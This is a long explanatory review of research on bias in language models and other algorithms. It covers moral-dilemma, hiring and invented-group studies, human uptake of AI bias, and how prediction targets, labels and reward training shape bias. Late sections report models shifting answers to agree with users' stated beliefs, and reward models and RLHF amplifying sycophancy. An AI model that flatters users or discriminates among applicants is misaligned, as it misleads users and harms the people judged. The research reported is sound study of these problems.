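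The size of the bias also depended on the form of the question. When Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time, GPT-4 said yes 91 percent of the time to female students studying science and 100 percent of the time to their studying humanities. The bias was much larger when GPT-4 had to divide the subjects between a woman and a man.

### Moral choices

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models directly with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In their first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans and several models responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. Some set self-interest against the common good, and others a cost-benefit calculation against a moral rule. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, used GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

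The models were more altruistic than the people. They also had a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for inaction over action. Cheung and colleagues found this again in a second, preregistered study with 490 people. In that study, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", whatever "no" meant in practice, and the people did not share this bias.

A model with this bias can give opposite advice about the same decision, depending on how the question is worded. Suppose a doctor is considering whether to break a patient's confidence to protect someone else. If the doctor asks, "Should I warn them?", the model tends to answer no, which means keeping the secret. If the doctor asks, "Should I keep this secret?", it also tends to answer no, which means giving the warning.

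This is some of the best evidence that models can show a human bias more strongly than people do, because the study gave both the same dilemmas, used a representative human sample, tested several models and included a replication. But it concerns a narrow kind of bias. Many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so a preference for inaction is not always a mistake. The models were also more altruistic than people, which few people would call a fault. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

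*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, using dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The models broadly shared people's preferences, such as saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to apply them more strictly.

### Biases about invented groups

A model can also form a bias it could not have copied from anyone. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a hiring game from psychology in which the player repeatedly assigns members of invented groups to jobs and learns from the results. The groups don't differ in ability, and because they are invented, the training text contains no stereotypes about them.

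The bias comes from exploring too little. If the first worker from one group does well as a cook, the safe choice is to pick another cook from the same group, and each success makes that choice look better. The player never discovers that members of the other groups cook equally well. People make this mistake too, but the models made it to a greater degree. They divided the groups sharply between jobs, and their assignments were less fair than those of the human participants. Newer and larger models divided the groups even more sharply.

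Wu and colleagues tried changing the models' inputs, restructuring the problem, and steering the models explicitly. Most of these changes had little effect, but giving the models an incentive to explore reduced the division reliably.

The game is a fair comparison, and it supports the claim that models can create biases as well as copy them. But when all groups are equally good at every job, a player loses nothing by sorting them into different jobs, so neither people nor models have much reason to stop. The result also applies mainly to systems that make a series of decisions and can see how the earlier ones turned out. A tool that scores each CV with no memory of previous applicants cannot learn a bias this way.

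*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) describes another way a model can acquire a bias that isn't present in people's preferences. ChatGPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of what other people had done, even when the reports clearly didn't show what those people preferred. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about human biases can become self-fulfilling, because models may imitate the behaviour the papers describe.

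### Hiring

Hiring has the best human baseline, because economists have run many experiments like Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 résumé study. The size of the human bias varies a lot between experiments. In the 2004 study, the callback rate was about 3.2 percentage points higher for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones. The gap was 1.6 points in a 2022 study by Kline, Rose and Walters, which sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies.

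Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the 2022 design with 14 language models. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, they made four pairs of applicants, identical except for their names. They gave each model one applicant at a time and had it answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

GPT-3.5, the only model in the test from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points. This is more than the bias found in one of the two human studies and less than in the other. The model gave the two applicants different answers in only 5.8 percent of pairs, but in those it chose the White-sounding name more than twice as often as the Black-sounding one. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the 13 also favoured women.

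*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two applicants whose résumés stated their gender, race and whether they had a disability. The paper compared the results with an analysis that pooled 169 experiments on human employers. The table shows how often each group succeeded relative to otherwise identical applicants. The figures for models cover the 20 that developers had tuned to follow instructions.

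| Applicants compared | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Black with White | 32% less often | 9% more often |
| Disabled with non-disabled | 41% less often | 6% less often |
| Women with men | 4% more often | 13% more often |

The models reversed the racial bias, greatly reduced the bias against disabled people, and increased the preference for women. A 13 percent advantage means that a model choosing between a woman and an equally qualified man picks the woman about 53 times in 100.

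The racial result again depends on the human baseline. Wang and colleagues also report the 2022 study of large US companies, in which Black applicants received roughly 9 percent fewer responses. The models' bias is about as large as those employers' but favors Black applicants.

The tasks also differed. A human employer can call back several of many applicants, but the 22 models tested in Rozado's *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) had to choose between two matched CVs. All 22 favoured women. A follow-up, the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, reported that the models came closer to parity when they rated CVs one at a time, so some of the apparent preference for women may come from the forced choice. The forced choice is unlikely to explain all of it, because the models that Gao and colleagues tested saw applicants individually.

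*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) covered eight models, several of them from 2023, and found that they generally rated women and minority applicants moderately higher. GPT-3.5's result in the later test may therefore not be typical of its generation. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment with five models and about 361,000 résumés, in which the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. A test that measured only the average for all Black applicants could miss this. Wang and colleagues, however, found no significant combined effect of race and gender.

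### Gaps that cancel out

Averages can hide gender bias as well. *Automating inequality?*, a study published in PNAS in November 2026, had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that a classifier could still identify the assigned gender 81 percent of the time after the researchers removed direct references to it. When models then screened the applications, the average gap between women and men was close to zero.

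Models tended to score women lower in jobs done mostly by men, and men lower in jobs done mostly by women, according to an assessment by Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). The difference in scores was only about 2.7 percent in the most segregated occupations, but where fewer than one worker in ten was a woman, female applicants were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. Carrasco Farré thinks auditors should examine each occupation separately, because auditors who rely on averages would approve a system that is unfair in particular jobs.

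The salaries the models recommended for women and men also differed by an average of 1.6 percent, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. Carrasco Farré notes that this is far below the actual pay gap between women and men. This doesn't show that the models are less biased than human managers, because the actual gap also reflects differences in jobs and hours. A direct comparison would need managers to recommend salaries for the same résumés.

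Telling the models to be neutral made almost no difference, while telling them to favour women overcorrected badly, changing scores by more than 20 percent. An employer who relies on a prompt instruction to remove bias should therefore measure the instruction's effect.

Algorithms other than language models have sometimes done better than people. In a 2018 study of bail decisions, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated that an algorithm predicting defendants' behaviour could let judges jail fewer people without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. The estimate came from a simulation based on past cases, and the algorithm was built for that one prediction. The study gives reason to doubt that automation always amplifies bias, but it provides little evidence about a general-purpose chatbot reading CVs.

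### Whether bias grows with each generation

Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite Bai's and Wu's studies as evidence that bias is increasing. Wu's study supports this claim, since newer models sorted the invented groups more sharply. Bai's study supports it less. Larger models had stronger word associations, but their decisions were no more biased than those of smaller models. Bai's team also tested all eight models within a few months of each other, and larger models are not necessarily newer.

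Whether more advanced models are more biased depends on whether "advanced" means larger, more capable or allowed to reason before answering. Li and colleagues found that within one family of Qwen models, larger models leaned more towards kinder answers. Across all the models they tested, though, more capable ones leaned slightly less, and letting a model reason before answering reduced the lean.

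In hiring, the trend on race was the opposite, at least among OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 favoured White-sounding names, GPT-4o mini favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no clear bias. This trend covers only three models, two of which are small versions of larger ones.

Tuning also has mixed effects, and appears to weaken some biases while strengthening others. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had only learned to predict text favoured their own group and disparaged others, much as people do, but only some of the tuned models did. But Wang and colleagues compared ten tuned models with their untuned versions and found that tuning made the advantages of women and Black applicants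 about five times as large and the disadvantage of disabled applicants two and a half times as large.

Nobody keeps a consistent record of biases in AI models, so Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose a public register. Independent auditors would run the same tests on each new model, covering both what it says about groups and how it treats them, so that results could be compared between models and over time. The register would cover biases beyond race and gender, such as judging people by their faces, and uses such as medical diagnosis and university admissions. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also want developers to keep old models available and give auditors access to versions from different stages of training.

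They propose attaching consequences to the results. Regulators might require a new model to be no more biased than its predecessors, much as they tighten efficiency standards for refrigerators. Regulators could also bar very biased models from high-stakes uses or tax developers based on how biased their models are. One of the three, Steven Lehr, owns shares in Cangrade, which works on removing bias from machine learning. The three state that Cangrade did not fund the commentary and does not expect to profit from it.

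The register would be useful even if the main claim is wrong, because it would show which biases were growing. To test whether models are more biased than people, it would also need results from people who took the same tests. The taxes and bans would be harder to design, because hiring studies disagree about which groups the models favour.

### Where models exceed people

The evidence does not support a general statement that language models are more biased than people. It does support the claim for some tasks.

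| Bias | Models compared with people | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring inaction in moral dilemmas | Larger | Cheung and colleagues |
| Answering "no" however the question is worded | Present in most models tested, but not in people | Cheung and colleagues |
| Sorting equally able groups into different jobs | Larger, especially in newer and bigger models | Wu and colleagues |
| Preferring female job applicants | Probably larger, though the tasks differed | Wang and colleagues |
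| Preferring White job applicants | Similar in GPT-3.5; absent or reversed in most later models | Gao and colleagues |
| Rejecting disabled job applicants | Much smaller | Wang and colleagues |
| Linking groups with stereotyped words | Unknown, because people did not take the same test | Bai and colleagues |

A model that is less biased than the average employer can still do harm that the average doesn't capture. Wang and colleagues point out that a minority of employers account for much of the discrimination in human hiring, whereas the biases they measured appeared in models from every developer they tested. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply to another firm, but that helps less if the other firm's software has the same bias.

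## Does AI make the people who use it more biased?

The University of Washington cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. A reviewer who notices a bias in the software can correct it. But a reviewer might also go along with the bias, or even adopt it and keep it after the firm stops using the software.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues claim that bias does spread from models to their users. The worry is about a loop with four steps:

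1. People label examples, with a slight bias.
2. A model trained on those labels has a larger bias.
3. People who use the model take on some of its bias.
4. Their decisions become training data for the next model.

Experiments support steps 1 to 3, and one study demonstrated all three in sequence. Step 4 is an inference, because none of the experiments described here retrained a model on the decisions of people it had influenced.

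### The faces experiment

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024, Nature Human Behaviour) followed the bias from labels to users, with 1,401 participants across all its experiments. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending a sad and a happy photograph, so they knew the right answers. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

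The participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. Most of this bias came from the first quarter of the trials, when the figure was 57 percent. It then fell to 52 percent.

Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, and it classified 65 percent of them as "more sad." When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it was 96 percent accurate and had almost no bias, so the earlier bias came from the labels.

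The labels were noisy as well as biased, since the participants were right only 63 percent of the time. To test whether the noise mattered, the researchers trained the classifier on two artificial sets of labels with the same small bias. In the table, bias is the number of percentage points by which the share of "more sad" answers exceeds 50 percent.

| Training labels | Bias in the labels | Bias in the model |
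|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, with 3 percent switched | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers, with a slight excess of "more sad" | 3 | 50 |

Random labels, like the blurry kitchen photographs, make the model always give the more common answer. A developer may therefore be able to reduce amplification by getting more accurate labels, even if those labels are still slightly biased.

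Another 50 people then did the task, first alone for 150 sets and then with the model for 300. For each of those 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the model's, and could change their own. They changed their answer in 33 percent of the cases where the model's answer differed from theirs.

Working with the model changed even the answers people gave before they saw the model's. These were "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time when people worked alone and 56.3 percent when they worked with the model. The figure rose from 50.7 percent in the first block of trials with the model to 61.4 percent in the last. People couldn't have been copying the model, because they had not yet seen its answer for that set of faces, so they had learned to judge the faces as sadder.

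### Compared with the influence of other people

Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the model. One group studied the original participants' answers and then judged new faces, answering "more sad" 54.8 percent of the time, not significantly more often than the original group. Another 50 people then saw this group's answers. They changed their answers in only 11 percent of disagreements, and their own judgements did not change significantly.

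The model's bias was about three times as large as the human group's, so participants had more bias to learn from it, and this comparison alone doesn't show that people trust machines more than each other. The researchers therefore ran the experiment twice more with false descriptions of the source. When they presented the model's answers as a person's, participants answered "more sad" 55.3 percent of the time by the last block. When they presented the human answers as an AI's, the figure reached 54.6 percent. Both the larger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI seem to have contributed.

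How the answers were described especially affected whether people changed their minds. When they disagreed with human answers that they believed came from an AI, they switched 32 percent of the time, almost three times as often as when they knew the answers were human.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised people's estimates by about two points, or by five in a follow-up where it was the only algorithm they used. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the effects were equally large. An employer therefore can't find out whether a tool is biasing its staff just by asking them.

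The last experiment used a real product, Stable Diffusion, which produced White men 85 percent of the time when asked for photographs of a financial manager. Participants chose which of six people of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32 percent of the time before seeing some of these images and 38 percent after. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no significant change. This experiment is closer to everyday use than the one with sad faces, though some participants may have reasonably taken the images as evidence about who does the job. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these effects last.

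### Following biased hiring recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether human reviewers would correct a biased hiring tool. The 528 participants, recruited online, screened applicants for 16 jobs in 1,526 usable trials. In each trial, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were equally qualified; two were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which let the researchers discard trials in which someone wasn't paying attention.

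Anyone who picked three of the four qualified applicants had to choose two from one group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues measured how often the White group got two. They simulated the AI recommendations, which let them set the bias exactly, and based the moderate level on the behaviour of three real language models. The results for well-paid jobs, such as management analyst, were as follows.

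| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White applicants | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

People followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly, whichever direction the bias ran. They departed significantly from the AI's recommendations only when the bias was severe, and even then they mostly followed them. In the low-paid jobs, they resisted severe bias slightly more but still followed the AI about 85 percent of the time.

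Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant resisted one kind of severe bias. When the AI matched the stereotype, recommending only White applicants for well-paid jobs or only non-White applicants for low-paid ones, these participants' choices differed by an average of 4 points from those they made without AI. When the AI reversed the stereotype, the difference was 49 points. Wilson and colleagues infer that people need to learn to notice unfamiliar biases as well as familiar ones. These results come from an exploratory analysis, so they are tentative and need further study.

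It is unclear whether training would help. Participants who took an implicit association test before screening résumés tended to choose about 13 percent more applicants who went against the stereotype. The university's account presents this as a 13 percent drop in bias, but none of the individual comparisons behind the figure was statistically significant. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* describes research in which telling people that a writing assistant was biased, before or after they used it, did not reduce its effect on their opinions.

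The hiring experiment probably overstates how far an experienced recruiter would follow a bad recommendation. Participants had to choose three of four equally good applicants, so they could let the AI break the tie without choosing a weaker applicant. The experiment also measured something different from the faces experiment, because participants made their unaided choices first and never screened applicants alone afterwards. The results therefore show that people deferred to the AI, not that they became more biased themselves. The distinction makes no difference to a rejected applicant, but it matters to an employer because deference should stop when the firm removes the tool, while a learned bias might persist.

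### Summaries that change what people buy

An AI can also influence a decision by changing the information people see. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise product reviews and news interviews. On average, the summaries changed the overall sentiment in 26 percent of cases, for example from negative to neutral.

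The researchers then had 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product 84 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for readers of the originals. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes the summary readers as 32 percent more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 60 percent in relative terms.

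The researchers deliberately chose examples in which the summary had changed the sentiment dramatically, so the result does not show that AI summaries usually increase sales by this much. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that the 84 percent figure was for positive summaries. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, which would presumably put buyers off. The buying study is stronger evidence that readers respond to a change in tone than that models generally make reviews more positive.

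Real customers respond to summaries, but not necessarily because of bias. Wang, Tong and Dong (2025), in *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, ran a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com and found that summaries were particularly effective at increasing orders when they offered non-redundant information.

### When the user supplies the slant

A model may also repeat users' own opinions back to them. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on ten topics, including abortion, gravity and the angles of a triangle. In some prompts, the user stated a belief and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. The researchers also reversed the beliefs and the questions, so that a model that ignored the user's belief would agree with it half the time. The models systematically adapted their answers to the prompt's framing, even on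 factual questions.

La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*, describes a similar result for politics from a Brazilian study of 21 models. The researchers asked each model the same questions with no information about the user, then with a left-wing user, and then with a right-wing one. Every model shifted towards the user's side, though by very different amounts. Llama 3.1 8B changed least, while Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 Nano changed most. The shifts were larger on public safety and the economy than on corruption and democratic institutions. The researchers suggest that preference training may be partly responsible, since people tend to like answers that agree with them.

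They fear that such answers will create echo chambers, but they measured the models' answers, not the users' beliefs. There is some evidence that flattery more generally does harm. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in Science in 2026, in which flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, and more inclined to trust the AI.

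Adopting a user's opinion is different from adopting a user's reasoning errors. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models for nine common errors, such as underestimating how long a project will take. It measured how much a model's decision changed when the problem was reworded to encourage the error. A score of 0 means no change, and scores near 1 mean a strong bias. Before deciding, the model received no user message, a neutral one, or one that showed biased reasoning. The table shows four of the eight models.

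| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

A biased message raised the bias score in six of the eight models compared with no message, left GPT-4o's unchanged and lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's. But a neutral message also raised the score in seven models, and in five of those, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, the score was lower after the biased message than after the neutral one. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that these models suppress biased output when a user states a bias openly.

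A user message that showed one kind of bias was also no more likely to produce that bias in the model than any other. Much of the increase seems to come from having a conversation at all, so testing a model only with isolated questions may underestimate its bias in normal use. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### When a loop grows and when it dies out

The loop closes only if decisions that a model has influenced become training data. This could easily happen in hiring, where last year's shortlists are an obvious source of examples for next year's software. A simple formula shows what happens to the bias each time the developer retrains the model:

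new bias = old bias × *a* × *c* × *r*

Here *a* is the factor by which the model multiplies the bias in its data, *c* is the share of the model's bias that users take on, and *r* is the share of the new training data that comes from those users. For simplicity, the formula assumes the rest of the new data is unbiased. The bias grows if *a* × *c* × *r* is more than 1 and dies out if it is less.

The faces experiment gives rough values. The model multiplied a 3-point bias by five, and users took on about 0.4 of the enlarged bias on average. With clean labels, the model did not enlarge the bias, so *a* was 1. The table shows three invented cases, each starting with a 3-point bias.

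| Times retrained | Noisy labels, all new data from users | Noisy labels, a quarter from users | Clean labels, all from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the growing case, the bias doubles twice and then stops at 20 points, because by then the model answers "more sad" every time. That is a bias of 50 points, and users take on 40% of it. In the other two cases the bias shrinks to zero, but only if the rest of the data is unbiased. If the other three quarters of the labels in the middle case kept the original 3-point bias, the total would rise to 4.5 points and stay there.

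The share that users take on also varies. It reached about three quarters by the end of the faces experiment but was at most a fifth in the dots experiment. At a fifth, even the growing case would stay at 3 points.

Hiring might work differently, because participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment copied moderate bias almost completely. If *c* and *r* are both 1, any amplification by the model accumulates with each retraining. A 6-point gap that widened by 5 percent per retraining, roughly as it did with the models that marked California science tests, would reach about 10 points after ten rounds. If reviewers copied only nine tenths of the model's bias, the gap would slowly shrink.

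An employer can estimate *c* by having some reviewers judge a random sample of applications without seeing the recommendations, then comparing their decisions with those of reviewers who do see them. Adding the decisions made without recommendations to the next training set would also lower *r*.

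## Where human judgement enters a model

People's judgement enters a model at several points besides labelling. Before anyone labels an example, a developer decides what the model should predict and which data it should learn from. Later, someone decides what training should reward, which scores count as a "yes" and which test results to report. Most of these decisions have several defensible answers. Researchers measure how much a decision matters by changing it, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the resulting models.

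### What to predict

Hospitals have no direct record of how much help each patient needs, so a model meant to find the neediest patients has to predict something else. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial tool that predicted patients' medical costs. Health systems used its scores to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

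At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3 percent of scores qualified automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, while White patients with the same score had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those who qualified. In a simulation, the researchers replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until both groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients rose to 46.5 percent.

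The tool did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. The researchers suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' biases reduce the care that Black patients receive. Even a perfect forecast of cost would therefore have underestimated their needs. A test for bias amplification would have missed the problem, because it would have compared the tool's predictions with its labels, which were the costs themselves.

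To isolate the effect of the target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients with the same method, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
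| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer could defend any of these targets, and the three models performed similarly at finding expensive or ill patients. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, and 19.2 percent of the patients enrolled in the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9 percent.

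The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same scores as White patients fell by 84 percent. Nothing suggests that the manufacturer had chosen cost carelessly, and a developer who followed the professional literature could easily have made the same choice. The Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to judge the ten most widely used tools, including this one. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional validity check, as a reliable measure of how much care people use.

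### Which data to use

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a model all the available data can make its predictions less accurate when it is trained on a proxy for the outcome of interest. Developers often do this because they assume the model will ignore whatever doesn't help.

Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed district. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so if the district itself has little effect on crime, that person has probably committed fewer offences and is less likely to offend again. But the heavier policing also makes that person more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests and uses the district as an input will therefore give the higher score to the person who is less likely to offend. Without the district,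 it would give both people the same score, which is closer to the truth.

A developer should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it correlates with the proxy and the real outcome in opposite directions. This result holds exactly when the model's prediction changes linearly with that input, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same pattern in more complex cases.

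A developer who can't replace a bad prediction target may still be able to reduce the harm by removing inputs. One test of this idea used a synthetic version of the hospital data, which imitates the original without exposing real patients. One model predicted cost from 150 inputs, including race, sex, age and past costs, while another used only the 128 that described current health. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it also selected more Black patients.

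A developer can apply the rule only if they know something about the real outcome. The hospital data included later illness, but nobody has a full record of crimes, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate who reoffended when they ran a similar test on 25,918 felony arrests. Which model did better depended on what they assumed about crime in heavily policed areas.

### Who labels, and what they are asked

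Suppose a school bans clothes that show a lot of skin, and a developer wants a model to enforce the ban. The developer could ask people whether each outfit breaks the rule, or ask only whether it shows a lot of skin and have a program apply the rule. The second method looks more objective, and its labels are easier to reuse.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that asking people whether an item breaks a rule gives different answers from asking them which features it has and then applying the rule. They wrote four simple codes, covering clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they collected 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labelled each one under each method. One group reported only which features were present, and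 the researchers counted any prohibited feature as a violation. The other group saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then gave their reasons.

The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8 percent of individual meals.

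The program that applied the rule was at most part of the cause, because people who only described the items also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than people judging violations did. Telling the describers the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. It also made no difference whether the people judging violations gave their verdict before or after their reasons. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when accusing someone of breaking a rule because a mistaken accusation could do more harm than a wrong description.

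The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgements of violations. Under every code, the models with factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the labels or discarding at least half of the data. For comments, changing the question improved accuracy by 5.5 percent and switching to a larger model by 2.1 percent, although this comparison is less certain because results varied a lot between training runs.

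This clearly shows that the wording of a question can make a model harsher. However, the codes were fictional and all the labellers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, so the size of the effect could be quite different among, say, experienced moderators. Which labels are better is also debatable, since a school that wants its dress code applied to the letter might prefer the harsher ones.

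Labels depend on who the labellers are as well as what they are asked. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, review earlier research in which labellers' beliefs and identities affected which comments they called toxic. Balagopalan and colleagues want developers to disclose the exact prompts they gave to labellers. Few do, and a buyer who sees only the finished labels cannot tell whether the labellers were asked a factual question or a question about rules.

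### What training rewards

In preference training, a slight preference among the people who compare answers can become a strong tendency in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this effect mathematically. The paper is about sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong, but the first part of its analysis applies to any feature of an answer, such as length.

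Suppose raters choose between a long and a short answer that are equally good, and pick the long one 55 percent of the time. The usual reward model then scores the long answer higher by the logarithm of 0.55 ÷ 0.45. Training favours high-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from where it started. If every long answer gets one score and every short answer another, the ideal result is

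odds of a long answer after training = odds before × (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))^*β*

where *p* is the share of raters' choices that went to the long answer, and *β* is how hard training pushes towards high scores. The table assumes that half of the model's answers were long at the start.

| Strength of training (*β*) | Long answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
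| 20 | 98% |

At a strength of 1, the model gives long answers as often as the raters prefer them. Above that, it gives them more often, and can reach 98 percent, a share that no rater in this example wanted. If the raters had no preference, the share would stay at 50 percent at any strength. The strengths are illustrative because realistic values depend on the scale of the scores.

In real comparisons, raters feel more strongly about some answers than others. Shapira and colleagues show that even if raters prefer agreeable answers in most pairs, a few agreeable answers that they strongly reject can make the average score favour less agreeable ones. So a developer can't predict the direction of the change just by counting which kind of answer won more often.

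The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the theory that training amplifies whatever the scores already favour. Because the experiment started from the reward models, it does not show how much of what the models favoured came from the raters.

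Some reward models also favour superficial features. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) give an example in which the reward model FsfairX slightly preferred a long answer with bold text to a short, correct one, even though the long answer falsely credited autumn colours to a special tree hormone. They tested three reward models on pairs of answers where the better one was already known.

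| Reward model | Correct when the better answer was longer | Correct when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| GRM | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| INF | 96.7% | 95.7% |

FsfairX had similar trouble when the better answer had fewer paragraphs or exclamation marks. The other two had almost no problem with length, so learning from comparisons does not inevitably produce a bias towards long answers.

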